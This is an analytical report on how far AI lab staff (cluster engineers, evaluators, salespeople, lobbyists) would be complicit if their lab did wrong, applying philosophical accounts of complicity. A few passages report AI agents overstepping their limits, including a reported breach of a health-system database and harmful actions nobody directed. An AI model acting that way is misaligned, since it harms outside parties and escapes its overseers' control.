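# Degrees of complicity among AI lab staff: infrastructure, evaluation, product and policy jobs

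## The jobs, the possible wrongs and what complicity means

Complicity is contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Moral philosophers and criminal courts both use the idea, and both treat it as a matter of degree. Someone who sells a burglar a ladder, knowing what it is for, and a friend who drives him to the house have both helped him, but few people would blame them equally. The same question of degree arises about the staff of frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

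People disagree about whether AI labs do wrong at all, but we can compare jobs at these labs without settling that. We can suppose that a lab did wrong in some stated way and ask how the blame would be divided among the engineer who kept the training cluster running, the tester who measured what the model could do, the salesperson who found customers for it and the lobbyist who argued against regulating it.

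### What the four groups do

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published credits that listed people under headings such as pretraining, evaluation and deployment. These credits are the best public account of who does what between the decision to train a model and its use by customers.

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. OpenAI divided the GPT-4 work into scaling the compute cluster (the linked processors on which training runs), writing the software that spreads one run across all of them, catching faulty hardware, gathering data, and choosing the model's design. It also listed "training run babysitting", which means watching the run and stepping in when something breaks. A more recent OpenAI advertisement, for a technical program manager in compute infrastructure, describes coordinating clusters across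 four outside cloud providers, keeping scorecards on which of them deliver on time, and cutting the delay before new machines are usable. Infrastructure work also continues after training. The team described in OpenAI's *Systems Generalist, GPT Infrastructure* builds software for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, and its engineers' work affects customers much more directly than the work of engineers who only train models.

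Capability evaluators test what a model can do, often whether it can do something dangerous. OpenAI's list of contributors to o1, a 2024 reasoning model, names 17 people under "Preparedness Evaluations" ("preparedness" is the company's word for its work on catastrophic risks). It credits others with red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Outside testers also took part, and their findings informed the company's risk assessments and the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI adds that taking part is not an endorsement of its deployment plans. This disclaimer is some evidence of the testers' aims, but it doesn't settle what effect their work had.

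Product, growth and sales staff turn the model into something people use and pay for. For GPT-4, they were product managers, designers of the web version, builders of the programming interface that other companies use to access the model, and people who handled pricing, contracts and launch partners. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) credits a lead for launch and deployment under a separate heading. Sales jobs have multiplied since. Antena 3's *Ce salarii au angajații OpenAI*, which draws on US filings for foreign hires in the last quarter of 2025, lists posts in sales and launch strategy, customer success and customer deployment. AI companies are also hiring engineers who work inside a client's business and fit the models to its needs. Vedomosti's *OpenAI планирует почти удвоить штат сотрудников до конца года* (2026) traces this practice to the data company Palantir.

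Policy and lobbying staff have no heading in the GPT-4 or o1 credits. Some people in the GPT-4 list have "policy" in their role, but there the word refers to the rules on what users may do with the model. Lobbyists meet legislators and regulators, comment on draft bills and work with trade associations. Their work affects the rules under which everyone else builds and ships models, but none of it is a step in building or shipping one.

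The four groups overlap. Three of the 17 preparedness evaluators for o1 are also listed among its research contributors, so they helped to build what they tested. In the GPT-4 credits, six of the 24 people who monitored the pretraining run also worked on capability evaluations, which OpenAI listed separately from safety evaluations. A grade of complicity therefore has to apply to a piece of work, and a person who does two kinds of work may need two grades.

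The size of each group is harder to establish, because the figures below are company totals. Vedomosti, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, with most of the hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees to 5,300 in the less than two years to the end of September 2026, according to the stock-market filing cited in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The balance at OpenAI is probably shifting towards the commercial side. Mediafax's *OpenAI vrea 8.000 de angajați până la finalul lui 2026* (2026) reports that the head of its applications division gave instructions to drop side projects and prioritise corporate customers, the coding model Codex and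 ChatGPT as a work tool.

### Complicity and its two neighbours

This report uses the definition of complicity from *On complicity and compromise* (2017) by Lepora, an aid worker, and Goodin, a philosopher, who had in mind humanitarian dilemmas such as feeding the hungry by way of a warlord. They define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution is secondary because the accomplice does not commit the wrong itself. Because it need only be potentially causal, help can count even when the wrongdoer turns out not to need it.

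People who commit a wrong together are co-principals. Each co-principal's act is part of the wrong itself, and on Lepora and Goodin's account each bears full responsibility for the outcome, shared with the rest. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives the example of a bank robbery, in which the lookout and the getaway driver are as much robbers as the people holding the guns. They have different tasks within a plan they have all adopted.

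Two other examples in that summary are closer to AI work. A researcher who develops a better face-recognition algorithm contributes to harms that others later do with it, but may not be to blame for them. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals in the tracking. The pretraining engineer looks more like the researcher. An engineer posted inside a client's business could be in the consultants' position if they built the system for a wrongful project of the client's. The two cases differ because the consultants took on a particular wrongful plan and carried out part of it, not because of technical skill or closeness to the machine.

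Association without contribution is also close to complicity but distinct from it. The summary lists four kinds: connivance (tacit assent), condoning (forgiving the wrong), consorting (keeping the wrongdoer's company) and contiguity (being physically near). An accountant who joins a lab a month after a harmful launch, and shrugs when she hears about it, condones the launch without having contributed to it. But association can become complicity. If executives go ahead with a harmful launch because they know nobody on the staff will object or report them, the staff's silence is one of the causes of the launch.

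Working at a lab is therefore not complicity by itself, but it can come close. On its o1 page, OpenAI thanks unnamed staff in finance, recruiting, legal and other teams, and says that "everyone at OpenAI has contributed to o1". Taken literally, this means that nobody at the company is merely associated with the model. Contributing to a model is still different from contributing to a wrong done with it. Suppose the wrong was that two executives hid a bad test result before release. The recruiter who hired the web designers helped o1 to exist, but contributed to the hiding only by helping to keep the company in business. Whether such slight support should count at all depends on how essential, central, proximate and reversible a contribution has to be to receive a grade.

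A person can also be complicit without being to blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame for it.

### Four candidate wrongs and who would commit them

Most criticisms of frontier labs fall under four charges. The charges differ in who the principal would be, meaning the person or body that commits the wrong.

The first possible wrong is the release of a product that the company knows harms its users. The wrongful act is the decision to launch the product, or to keep selling it after evidence of harm emerges. The principals are most naturally the company and the executives who approved the release. A product manager may also be a principal, rather than an accomplice, if she designed the feature that causes the harm and pressed for it while knowing what it did, because her work is then part of the wrong itself.

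A second charge is that a lab lets its agents intrude on outside systems. Agents are models that act through software tools over many steps with little supervision. One of the intrusions of 2026, according to a report mentioned in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, was an OpenAI model's breach of Australia's health-system database. The human wrong would be running agents without adequate containment when there was reason to expect trouble, and the principals would be the company and the managers who authorised the run. Labs will find it hard to claim they were surprised, because the risk is already on record. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) quotes the first risk factor in Anthropic's filing, which warns that its models have misbehaved in the past, including by "taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed".

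The third candidate is recklessly exposing the public to catastrophe. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so the wrong is complete even if the catastrophe never comes, just as drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. It seems more accurate to say that each firm commits its own wrong than to treat several firms as joint principals, even though each points to the speed of the others. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic commits to hosting outside evaluators but will not slow down on its own, because it holds that anything further has to be industry-wide. Co-principals in Lepora and Goodin's sense share a plan, whereas competing labs mostly have separate plans that make one another worse. The danger to the public comes from the firms' combined conduct, but they would become co-principals only if they agreed among themselves to keep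 going.

The fourth possible wrong is defeating protective law. Lobbying is lawful and often useful, so a company does wrong only if it does something more, such as misleading legislators about a danger or spending heavily to defeat a rule it believes would protect people. A legislator or governor usually takes the final step, by voting no or vetoing, and is responsible for that choice, so the company's wrong has to lie in its own conduct. Joint principals are easier to find here than in the race for capability, because companies can fund a trade association with an agreed plan. The lobbyist's position is also unusual, because if the wrong is misleading a committee, the lobbyist who misleads it is the one who commits the wrong.

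Holding "the company" responsible is not simple in any of these cases. The main worry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, is that blaming a group for what a few members directly caused may be unjust to the rest. Knowing who controls the company at least helps to identify those few. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a single share held by the seven co-founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, while a separate trust generally has the power to choose the majority of the board. Mint adds that four of the seven founders can decide an ordinary issue. Employees will get stock that votes only on certain limited matters, but Mowshowitz notes that these votes let the founders and employees together overrule the trust. An engineer taking part in such a vote would be helping to make the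 company's decision rather than to carry it out.

### Why a grade needs a named wrong

How complicit a cluster engineer is depends on the wrong in question. If the wrong is recklessly training a dangerous model, the engineer who kept the training run going made a large contribution, perhaps a necessary one. If it is a chatbot feature that harms teenagers, someone else decided on the feature long after the engineer's part was over. If it is deceiving a legislature, the engineer probably contributed nothing. The lobbyist's degrees of complicity would run roughly the other way. A single episode can also contain more than one wrong. The summary of Lepora and Goodin's book describes a man who helps to plan a robbery and then backs out. He is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery.

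The wrong also has to be specific enough to be tied to a particular decision made at a known time. "Building AI" is too broad, because almost everyone at a lab contributed to it, so the label hides most of the differences between them.

The grades are conditional, so someone who thinks the labs have done nothing wrong can use them too. A person who defends a release can accept that, if it was wrong, the manager who pushed it through is more to blame than the engineer who trained the model. An engineer who is 90% sure that her employer acts well may still want to know how much she would be to blame if she is mistaken, and whether moving to another team would reduce that blame.

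A more general doubt is that blame in a large organisation cannot be divided at all. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He rejected two common solutions, holding only the person at the top responsible and holding the whole collective responsible, because both distort what responsibility means. He proposed judging officials individually by what their acts caused and how far they willed those acts. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) extended the problem to complex organisations in general. The philosopher Philip Pettit went further with a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*,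 reply that both conclusions are premature and result mainly from the method of analysis. A lab with thousands of staff is a fair test of these views, and each job in it should be judged by Thompson's two criteria, cause and will.

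## Grading a contribution: essentiality, centrality, proximity and reversibility

Thompson's first criterion, what a person's acts caused, does little to distinguish between people at a lab where hundreds worked on the same model, because nearly all of them helped cause whatever the model led to. Grading their contributions requires a measure of how much each person contributed, which Lepora and Goodin developed in their 2013 book, *On complicity and compromise*.

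### The formula

Lepora and Goodin make blame for complicity depend on the badness of the principal's wrong, the helper's responsibility for her own act, the size of her contribution, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* the formula reads:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and whether she knew or should have known both that she was contributing to the act and that it was wrong. Contribution covers centrality, proximity, reversibility and timing, as well as her part in making the plan and how closely she adjusted her work to what the others were doing. Shared purpose covers how far her aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them and whether they guide what she does.

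Suppose every factor runs from 0 to 1. A salesperson acts with full responsibility (1) and makes a middling contribution (0.5) to a serious wrong (0.8), without sharing its aim. Her blame is 0.4. If she shares the aim to a degree of 0.3, her blame rises to 0.7. If her manager also misled her, reducing her responsibility to 0.5, her blame falls to 0.35. These numbers are invented and have no unit. The abstract of *On complicity and compromise* describes the formula as a decision heuristic, an aid to thinking a case through.

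The badness in the formula is how bad the wrong is, regardless of how much the wrongdoer is to blame. In an example from *On complicity and compromise*, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Lepora and Goodin think lawyers are wrong to tie a helper's guilt to the guilt of the person helped. At a lab, if a chief executive approves a harmful release because her staff hid a test result, her ignorance may excuse her, but it doesn't excuse the staff who hid it.

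In another of the book's examples, a scientist sells the same essential bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other drops its bomb on civilians. Other things being equal, the second sale is worse because it makes the same contribution to a worse act.

The formula doesn't apply to co-principals or to acts that could make no causal difference. Without the second exclusion, someone who only cheered the wrongdoer on from a distance would still score as complicit because of the shared-purpose term.

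The formula gives pro tanto blame, which counts against an act but can be outweighed by the good the act does. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, applied the framework to employees. Their example is a doctor at a fertility clinic that advertises "add-ons", extra treatments with little evidence behind them, and whose board encourages doctors to use them routinely. A doctor who knowingly offers them is complicit, and so owes some response, such as challenging the policy or at least declaring and justifying her part in it. Whether she is to blame all things considered depends on that response. Hugo Slim, reviewing *On complicity and compromise*, notes that this sets a low threshold. Lepora and Goodin want people to recognise that they have "a case to answer" before they are too involved to turn back.

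### Essentiality and centrality

A contribution is definitely essential if the wrong could not happen by any route without it. The person who smuggles a rifle past security to a sniper makes an essential contribution to the murder. Lepora and Goodin count only routes close to the actual situation. Otherwise hardly anything would be essential, since the sniper might have found a rifle lying on the roof.

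A potentially essential contribution is necessary in some of the ways the wrong could come about, but not in all of them. The example in *On complicity and compromise* is a back-up assassin, who is there in case the first assassin's gun jams. The first assassin's shot kills, so the back-up is not needed, but beforehand the death could realistically have depended on her. Similarly, if a training run was itself reckless, an engineer on call overnight during the run made a potentially essential contribution even if nobody called him.

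Centrality expresses this as a number. Each route by which the wrong might happen has a probability, and centrality is the total probability of the routes on which the contribution is necessary, divided by the total probability of all the routes.

A hypothetical lab is about to release a chatbot feature that its own tests found harmful. The feature could reach the public in the lab's app on the planned date (probability 0.4), in the app after a delay (0.3), through the programming interface that other companies use (0.2) or inside a partner's product (0.1). A designer whose work is needed only for the app is necessary on the first two routes, so her centrality is (0.4 + 0.3) ÷ 1, or 0.7. An engineer whose servers carry all four versions has a centrality of 1, and a lawyer needed only for the partner's contract has a centrality of 0.1.

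The weights matter because an unweighted count depends on how finely we divide the routes. With four routes, the unweighted count gives the designer two out of four, or 0.5. If we split the planned launch into a morning launch and an evening launch at 0.2 each, the unweighted count becomes three out of five, while the weighted figure stays at 0.7.

A potentially essential contribution can be very small. If the first assassin has a 90% chance of succeeding and the back-up has a 50% chance when he fails, the victim dies in 95 cases out of 100. The back-up is necessary in five of those, so her centrality is about 0.05.

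The same arithmetic applies to persuasion. Suppose a manager's speech in a meeting raises the chance of a harmful launch from 50% to 80%. Out of every 100 such meetings, 80 lead to a launch, and 30 of those launches would not have happened without her speech. Her centrality is 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375. Lobbyists and salespeople mostly contribute this way, by changing the odds of someone else's decision.

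Centrality doesn't measure how likely the wrong is. If the chatbot launch had only a half chance of happening, the four probabilities would halve and the designer's score would still be 0.7. It also matters whether one is measuring the contribution of a role or of the person who fills it. Stanbury and colleagues rate the fertility doctor's contribution as significant because clinics cannot offer most add-ons without a doctor. That shows that the clinic needs doctors, but not that it needs this one. The same distinction applies to any engineer whom the lab could replace.

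### Proximity

Proximity is how close an act is to the wrong in the chain of causes, not physical distance. The more choices and chance events that lie between a contribution and the wrong, the less certain it is that one will lead to the other. *On complicity and compromise* gives this uncertainty as the reason for judging less proximate contributions more lightly.

One of the book's cases, as Slim describes it, is a Nazi postman who delivers death sentences and plans for the Holocaust along with other mail. Once he has handed over a death sentence, perhaps only an official's decision to obey and an executioner's to carry it out remain. After he delivers a set of plans, many people have still to approve them, find the means and act. His work is the same on both doorsteps and so is his distance from the people who read the letters, but the death sentence is more proximate to a killing. (What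 he knew about the envelopes is a separate matter, and it affects his responsibility.)

Since the discount comes from uncertainty, counting steps can mislead. If four decisions stand between an engineer's work and a harmful release, and each has an 80% chance of going the wrong way, the chance that all four do is about 41%. If each decision is a formality with a 99% chance of approval, the figure is 96%, and being four steps away does little to reduce the engineer's blame. A lab's review stages therefore reduce the blame of people earlier in the chain only to the extent that those people can expect the reviews to stop a harmful release.

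In two experiments, proximity had little effect on how people judged offenders. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, gave British participants short stories in which one person tells another to carry out a harmful act. In one version the victim dies of an attack, while in another she survives with a damaged leg and later dies in a fall caused by the injury. Across 256 participants, the extra step slightly lowered ratings of how far the two offenders caused the outcome and how much punishment they deserved, but it made no significant difference to blame. In a later experiment with 384 people, in which the stories stated what each offender had intended, the extra step had no significant effect on any of the three ratings. The stories described individual crimes, which are very different from a company's approval chain, and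 popular opinion cannot settle how much proximity should count. Still, the results suggest that most people would be little more lenient towards a staff member who wanted the harmful outcome because that person was further back in the chain.

### Reversibility and timing

Lepora and Goodin point out that an irreversible act can strongly influence a wrong even if it comes early in the chain, because it may lock in the later acts that lead to the wrong.

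Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is hard to reverse because the lab can't recall copies that outsiders have made. The employee who posts the files may be many choices away from a person who misuses the model a year later, but the lab can't cut off a user who runs his own copy. If an engineer finishes training a model that stays on the lab's own servers, the company can still decide not to release it. Reversibility also shrinks gradually. Cancelling a release gets harder once the company has announced a date, signed customers and spent the expected revenue, so the people who make those commitments have helped make the release harder to reverse.

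Timing, which Lepora and Goodin call temporality, matters because an act that comes after one wrong, such as condoning it, may come before the next and contribute to it. Suppose a press officer tells reporters that a chatbot did no harm, knowing that it did. If the company has already withdrawn the product for good, she cannot have contributed to the harm it caused, though her lie is still wrong. If the product is still on sale, her statement may help keep it there, in which case she contributes to the harm that follows.

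Their 2017 article, *On complicity and compromise*, also mentions how frequent a contribution is. Frequency could distinguish an engineer who keeps a cluster running every day from one who helped with it once, even if both did the same kind of work.

### Why the grade looks forward

All these criteria apply to what a person could have expected when she acted. Lepora and Goodin's reason is that morality has to guide people's actions before they know how things will turn out, so others should later judge them by what they could and should have foreseen. Centrality would also make little sense in hindsight, because only the route that events took would be left to consider.

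The back-up assassin is graded no more leniently because the first gun worked, and neither is an engineer who prepared a reckless release that an unrelated power failure stopped. But a disaster that nobody could have predicted doesn't raise a grade. The same job can also become worse as its risks become known. Someone who set loosely supervised agents running after Anthropic disclosed the danger in its stock-market filing is more culpable than someone who did so before the risk was known.

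### The Rwandan refugee camps

Lepora and Goodin tested their framework on the aid agencies that worked in the camps around Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (Lepora and Goodin, 2011) used the case to distinguish forms of complicity. The later, longer treatment in *On complicity and compromise* shows how the criteria work together.

More than two million people fled Rwanda, including the leaders of the defeated army, who had committed the genocide and now took control of the refugee camps. They diverted aid, recruited and trained fighters, killed opponents, and hid from punishment behind the refugees. Lepora and Goodin grade the wrong of using civilians as a human shield, not the genocide, to which the aid agencies had not contributed.

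The most serious contribution, on their account, was setting up the camps without separating the militias from the civilians, even though international law requires it. This failure was definitely essential to what followed, because if the militias had been kept out, their leaders could not have used positions in the camps to divert aid or shelter behind refugees. It was also close to irreversible. Separating the two groups later proved impossible in practice, and everyone who entered had automatically received irrevocable refugee status, which protected them from being sent home.

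Later decisions strengthened the leaders further. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, hired 300 people to improve security, and camp leaders chose them. It also asked for lists of people entitled to food. The militia leaders compiled the lists, which gave them an easy way to steal food.

Food and water supplied during the cholera epidemic of July 1994 rank lower. They were potentially essential to the wrong only if the militias diverted them for military use and, on some likely course of events, could not have managed without them. Even then, Lepora and Goodin think medical and logistical help at the height of the epidemic was right, because it did more good than the complicity did harm. Where the harm outweighed the good, agencies should have refused to take part.

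Some of the staff described their position in terms an engineer at an AI lab might use. A nurse said she closed her eyes and treated people. A water specialist said he brought the equipment, showed people how to use it, and was done. Lepora and Goodin think "connivance" (tacit assent) may fit such individuals but is too weak for the organisations, which knew how the camps were run and that the militias would take a share of whatever they supplied. Lepora and Goodin call the organisations' part "complicity simpliciter", meaning a knowing contribution that fits none of the more specific types. An employer and an employee can therefore deserve different grades for delivering the same equipment.

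Under these grades, the heaviest responsibility unexpectedly falls on the officials who had decided, months earlier, who could enter and on what terms. The people who handed out food bear less, although they were the closest to the abuse and the most visible. At a lab, the equivalent of those officials might be whoever set the rules for access to a model before any customer used it.

### Gardner's rival account of causation

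The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices, like principals, make a difference to a wrong, and that they do so through what the principals do. The paper starts from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave person may be unable to keep the lie out of the world but can refuse to let it come through him. Gardner rejected what this remark suggests, that people can be implicated in a wrong without making any difference to it.

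His main example is a hired killing. If I pay a hitman and he kills my enemy, I have caused the death, but he is the killer and I am his accomplice. Many other wrongs, including torture and deceit, are also ones a person cannot commit through somebody else, but can only help another person commit. English criminal law gives less weight to the difference between killer and accomplice. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, quotes the 1861 statute under which anyone who aids or procures a serious offence can be punished as a principal offender, and he argues for abandoning accomplice liability.

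Gardner argued, against a common view, that the payment is still causally linked to the death even though the hitman chooses freely. The hitman might change his mind, but the wind might also change after someone throws a ball, and nobody concludes that the thrower had no effect on where it landed. Only an abnormal intervention breaks the causal chain. This matters at a lab because almost everything an engineer, a tester or a lobbyist contributes passes through someone else's decision. When an executive approves a release on the strength of a test report, or a legislator votes against a bill after a briefing, that decision is what the report or briefing was for, so it would be odd to call it an abnormal intervention.

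Lepora and Goodin can accept this, since for them a later choice lowers the grade without removing it. They disagree with Gardner about help that fails. For Gardner, someone who tries to assist a wrong but has no effect on the wrongdoer may have acted wrongly, but is not complicit. Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that were only potentially causal. Suppose a lobbyist sends a misleading memo to a senator who never reads it. On Gardner's view the lobbyist has attempted something bad and failed, while on Lepora and Goodin's he is complicit in the vote, to a degree that depends on how likely the memo was to matter when he sent it. Their view is more useful to someone deciding whether to do a piece of work, because she cannot yet know whether it will have an effect. Gardner's fits better when people assign blame afterwards and have a record of who read what.

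Help can be effective without being necessary. If a burglar uses my tools to break into a house she could have entered without them, I am still complicit on Gardner's view, because my tools contributed to the burglary that took place.

Gardner didn't offer a scale to replace Lepora and Goodin's, and his later work gives some reason to doubt that one scale would be enough. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008), he defended "causal pluralism", the view that accomplices make different types of causal contribution. The hired-killer case gives another reason for doubt. In the experiments by Cheung and colleagues, participants thought the victim was more likely to have died anyway without the attacker than without the person who ordered the attack (22.6% against 14.8%), but they still blamed the attacker more. If blame depended on centrality alone, they would have blamed the person who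 ordered the attack more, so people seem to respond to the kind of part someone played as well as to how necessary it was.

On Gardner's account, failing to prevent a wrong can also make someone an accomplice to it, and no general rule exempts bystanders. Practical considerations usually protect them, since most people are better placed to avoid their own wrongs than to stop other people's, and interfering everywhere would be a poor use of their attention. That protection is weaker for some lab staff than for others. A recruiter who hears rumours about a model can do little to stop its release, but a tester who has seen the dangerous result and whose report the executives are waiting for is much better placed to do so, partly because of what she knows.

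## Grading the person's stance: knowledge, choice, planning and shared purpose

A tester who knows about a dangerous result is better placed to stop a release and has less excuse for doing nothing. Thompson's second criterion, will, covers whether she has an excuse. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, responsibility multiplies both halves, so someone who had no choice, or who could not have known what she was helping with, earns no blame.

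### Choice and knowledge

An act is fully voluntary only if the person had a reasonable alternative. A bank teller held at gunpoint has none, but an AI researcher can usually resign and find other well-paid work. Resigning can still cost the researcher money. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

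OpenAI required Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in 2024, to promise not to disparage the company if he wanted to keep shares he had already earned. He refused to sign, and in the end he kept the shares. He also recalled a researcher telling him that he was now nobody and asking who would protect him. New York magazine interviewed him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for *What Would You Do If Your Employer Could Destroy the World?* (October 2026). The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarises the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*.

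Losses like these help explain why people stay, but giving up a gain is different from acting under threat. These losses reduce responsibility only slightly for someone with savings and other job offers. A junior engineer whose right to live in the country depends on her job has a stronger excuse.

The knowledge condition has two parts: knowing that one is contributing to an act, and knowing that the act is wrong. A person can meet one without the other. A cluster engineer knows that she is helping to train a model. If the wrong is training it recklessly, she knows that she is contributing to the act, but she may sincerely believe that the company is right to go ahead. That belief doesn't fully excuse her, because Lepora and Goodin also hold people responsible for what they should have known. If the wrong is hiding a test result, she may never learn that it happened.

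### Plan-makers and plan-takers

Lepora and Goodin compare two scientists who work on a bomb, one who helps shape the plan and one who works to a specification. Both may be indispensable and know what the bomb is for, but the first is more to blame because she helped decide what everyone else would do.

Plan-takers can still differ in how closely they respond to the plan. If the second scientist delivers her part and takes no further interest, she responds much less than a colleague who follows the whole project and reworks his part whenever another team changes its design. Coxon described this responsiveness at Anthropic in his New York interview. He said staff there call themselves ants and readily move to duller, lower-status work when the company's mission seems to need it.

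Most lab staff carry out plans made by others on the largest questions. The Decoder reports that when employees raised concerns about OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told them "You don't get to weigh in on that". An employee shut out of a decision like this has little or no role in planning it. But she now knows the plan and knows that she can't change it, so she is no less responsible for choosing to keep working on it.

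David Robinson's position at OpenAI was harder to classify. In the resignation essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He left because he thought the labs were not nearly careful enough. If a reckless release complied with the framework, he helped write the rules that allowed it. But if executives broke the framework to make the release, it would be unfair to count his planning against him, because he had planned for a safer course.

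A person can also contribute to planning by spreading an idea that others adopt. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, has said he regrets helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. He thinks he should have realised that the phrase would give licence to sloppiness. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success. If Brundage is right about what he could have foreseen, he was a plan-maker for releases he did no technical work on.

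### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that anyone who intentionally does her part in a joint project is accountable for what the participants do together, regardless of how much difference her own contribution made.

Kutz's best-known case is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when British and American aircraft set the city on fire and killed about 25,000 people. So many bombers took part that the firestorm would have been much the same without any one crew member. Kutz still holds each of them accountable for the destruction, because each set out to do his share of it and can say with the others that "we did it".

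Lepora and Goodin could probably agree with Kutz about the aircrews, by treating them as co-principals who carried out parts of a common plan. They would disagree with him about people further from the act. For a mechanic who serviced one of the bombers, Lepora and Goodin would ask how central and proximate his repairs were, while Kutz would ask whether the mechanic saw the repairs as his part in the raids.

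Kutz's view implies that engineers, evaluators and salespeople who see themselves as working together to release a model are all accountable for the release, however small their individual parts. The Dresden analogy is weaker for the harm that follows, because the bomber crews set out to burn a city and lab staff do not set out to hurt anyone. A closer comparison would be a crew that aims at a railway yard and expects the houses around it to burn.

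Kutz also set two limits on accountability. Participants are not accountable for what a member does outside any plausible version of the shared goal, which would protect most of the staff if two executives hid a test result. They are also not accountable for unintended effects that the group could not reasonably have expected. The second limit gives a lab's staff little protection when its AI agents break into outside systems, at least since Anthropic warned investors that its models had already taken harmful actions nobody directed.

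Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, argue that Kutz blames people for too much. Kutz bases accountability on the group's action expressing each member's own will, but members rarely want exactly the same thing. He also ignores differences in how members pursue the group's goal. Someone who runs down the street shouting that the shops are ripe for looting does more than someone who slips into a shop that others have already broken open, yet for Kutz both are accountable for the same thing. Third, he overlooks what members know about each other. If three siblings set out to protect the youngest from a bully, and one of them unexpectedly beats the bully up, Kutz's principle makes the other two accountable for the beating as well, though he allows that they may be accountable to a lesser degree.

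### How shared intention, influence and common knowledge widen blame

Collins and de Haan separate the scope of blame (what a person is to blame for) from its degree (how much she is to blame for it). The scope can range from only a member's own portion of the group's harm to all of it, which is Kutz's view. Between these extremes, the members' portions overlap, so two people can both be to blame for what one of them did. The overlap grows with the members' shared intention, their influence over one another, and their common knowledge of both.

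Intentions can be shared strongly or weakly. Two murderers who each want to commit the crime together and coordinate their plans share an intention strongly. Drivers who pollute the air have only a broad preference in common. Most employees of a large company are closer to the drivers, since many intend to earn a salary and have no intention about the company's goals. A lab's staff may share an intention more strongly because of its mission, especially if they took the job for that reason.

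A person who persuades a colleague to contribute to a harm shares the blame for that contribution, and so does anyone who could reasonably have talked the colleague out of it but didn't try. This widens the responsibility of senior staff in particular. A research lead whose objection would delay a launch is responsible for more of what her team does than a new recruit whom nobody consults.

In its strongest form, common knowledge means that each person knows what the others intend, knows that they know what she intends, and so on. In a large company it usually takes a weaker form, in which people know only what colleagues in general are aiming at. Messages sent inside Anthropic after Coxon resigned are some evidence that staff there knew of each other's fears. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.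 Staff could know that their colleagues were afraid without knowing that they intended to continue, but people who worked side by side on the next model could hardly have missed that intention.

Collins and de Haan conclude that members of open and democratic organisations are likely to answer for more of what the group does, because they know and influence each other more. Low-level employees whom a company keeps uninformed answer for less. Coxon described extensive written argument among Anthropic's staff, so if the company did wrong, they may each answer for more of it than staff at a more secretive lab would. They aren't necessarily more to blame for their own part, because Collins and de Haan hold that luck affects the scope of a person's responsibility, while its degree depends mainly on the person's own choices and state of mind.

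The severity of the overall harm still limits the degree of blame. Collins and de Haan imagine a man who goes along with whatever his group does, whether it steals a wallet or commits genocide. In their invented figures, his blame can range from 1 to 20 units for the theft and from 2,000 to 3,000 for the genocide.

Lepora and Goodin's formula has a weakness in that it multiplies contribution by badness but adds shared purpose without adjusting it for badness. If two people are fully responsible and each has a contribution of 0.5, an eager accomplice to a wallet theft (badness 0.01, shared purpose 1) scores about 1, while a reluctant contributor to genocide (badness 1, shared purpose 0) scores 0.5. The formula is therefore safer for comparing people who contributed to the same wrong than for comparing a chatbot designer with an engineer on a potentially catastrophic project.

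### Sharing the aim and accepting the risk

Nobody at the labs appears to want a catastrophe, but an employee can share the executives' aim of building the model, their willingness to take the risk that comes with it, or both. Wanting to build a powerful model is no more wrong in itself than wanting to drive home. If the wrong is recklessness, an employee shares the wrongful part of the company's attitude only if she too is willing to take the unjustified risk.

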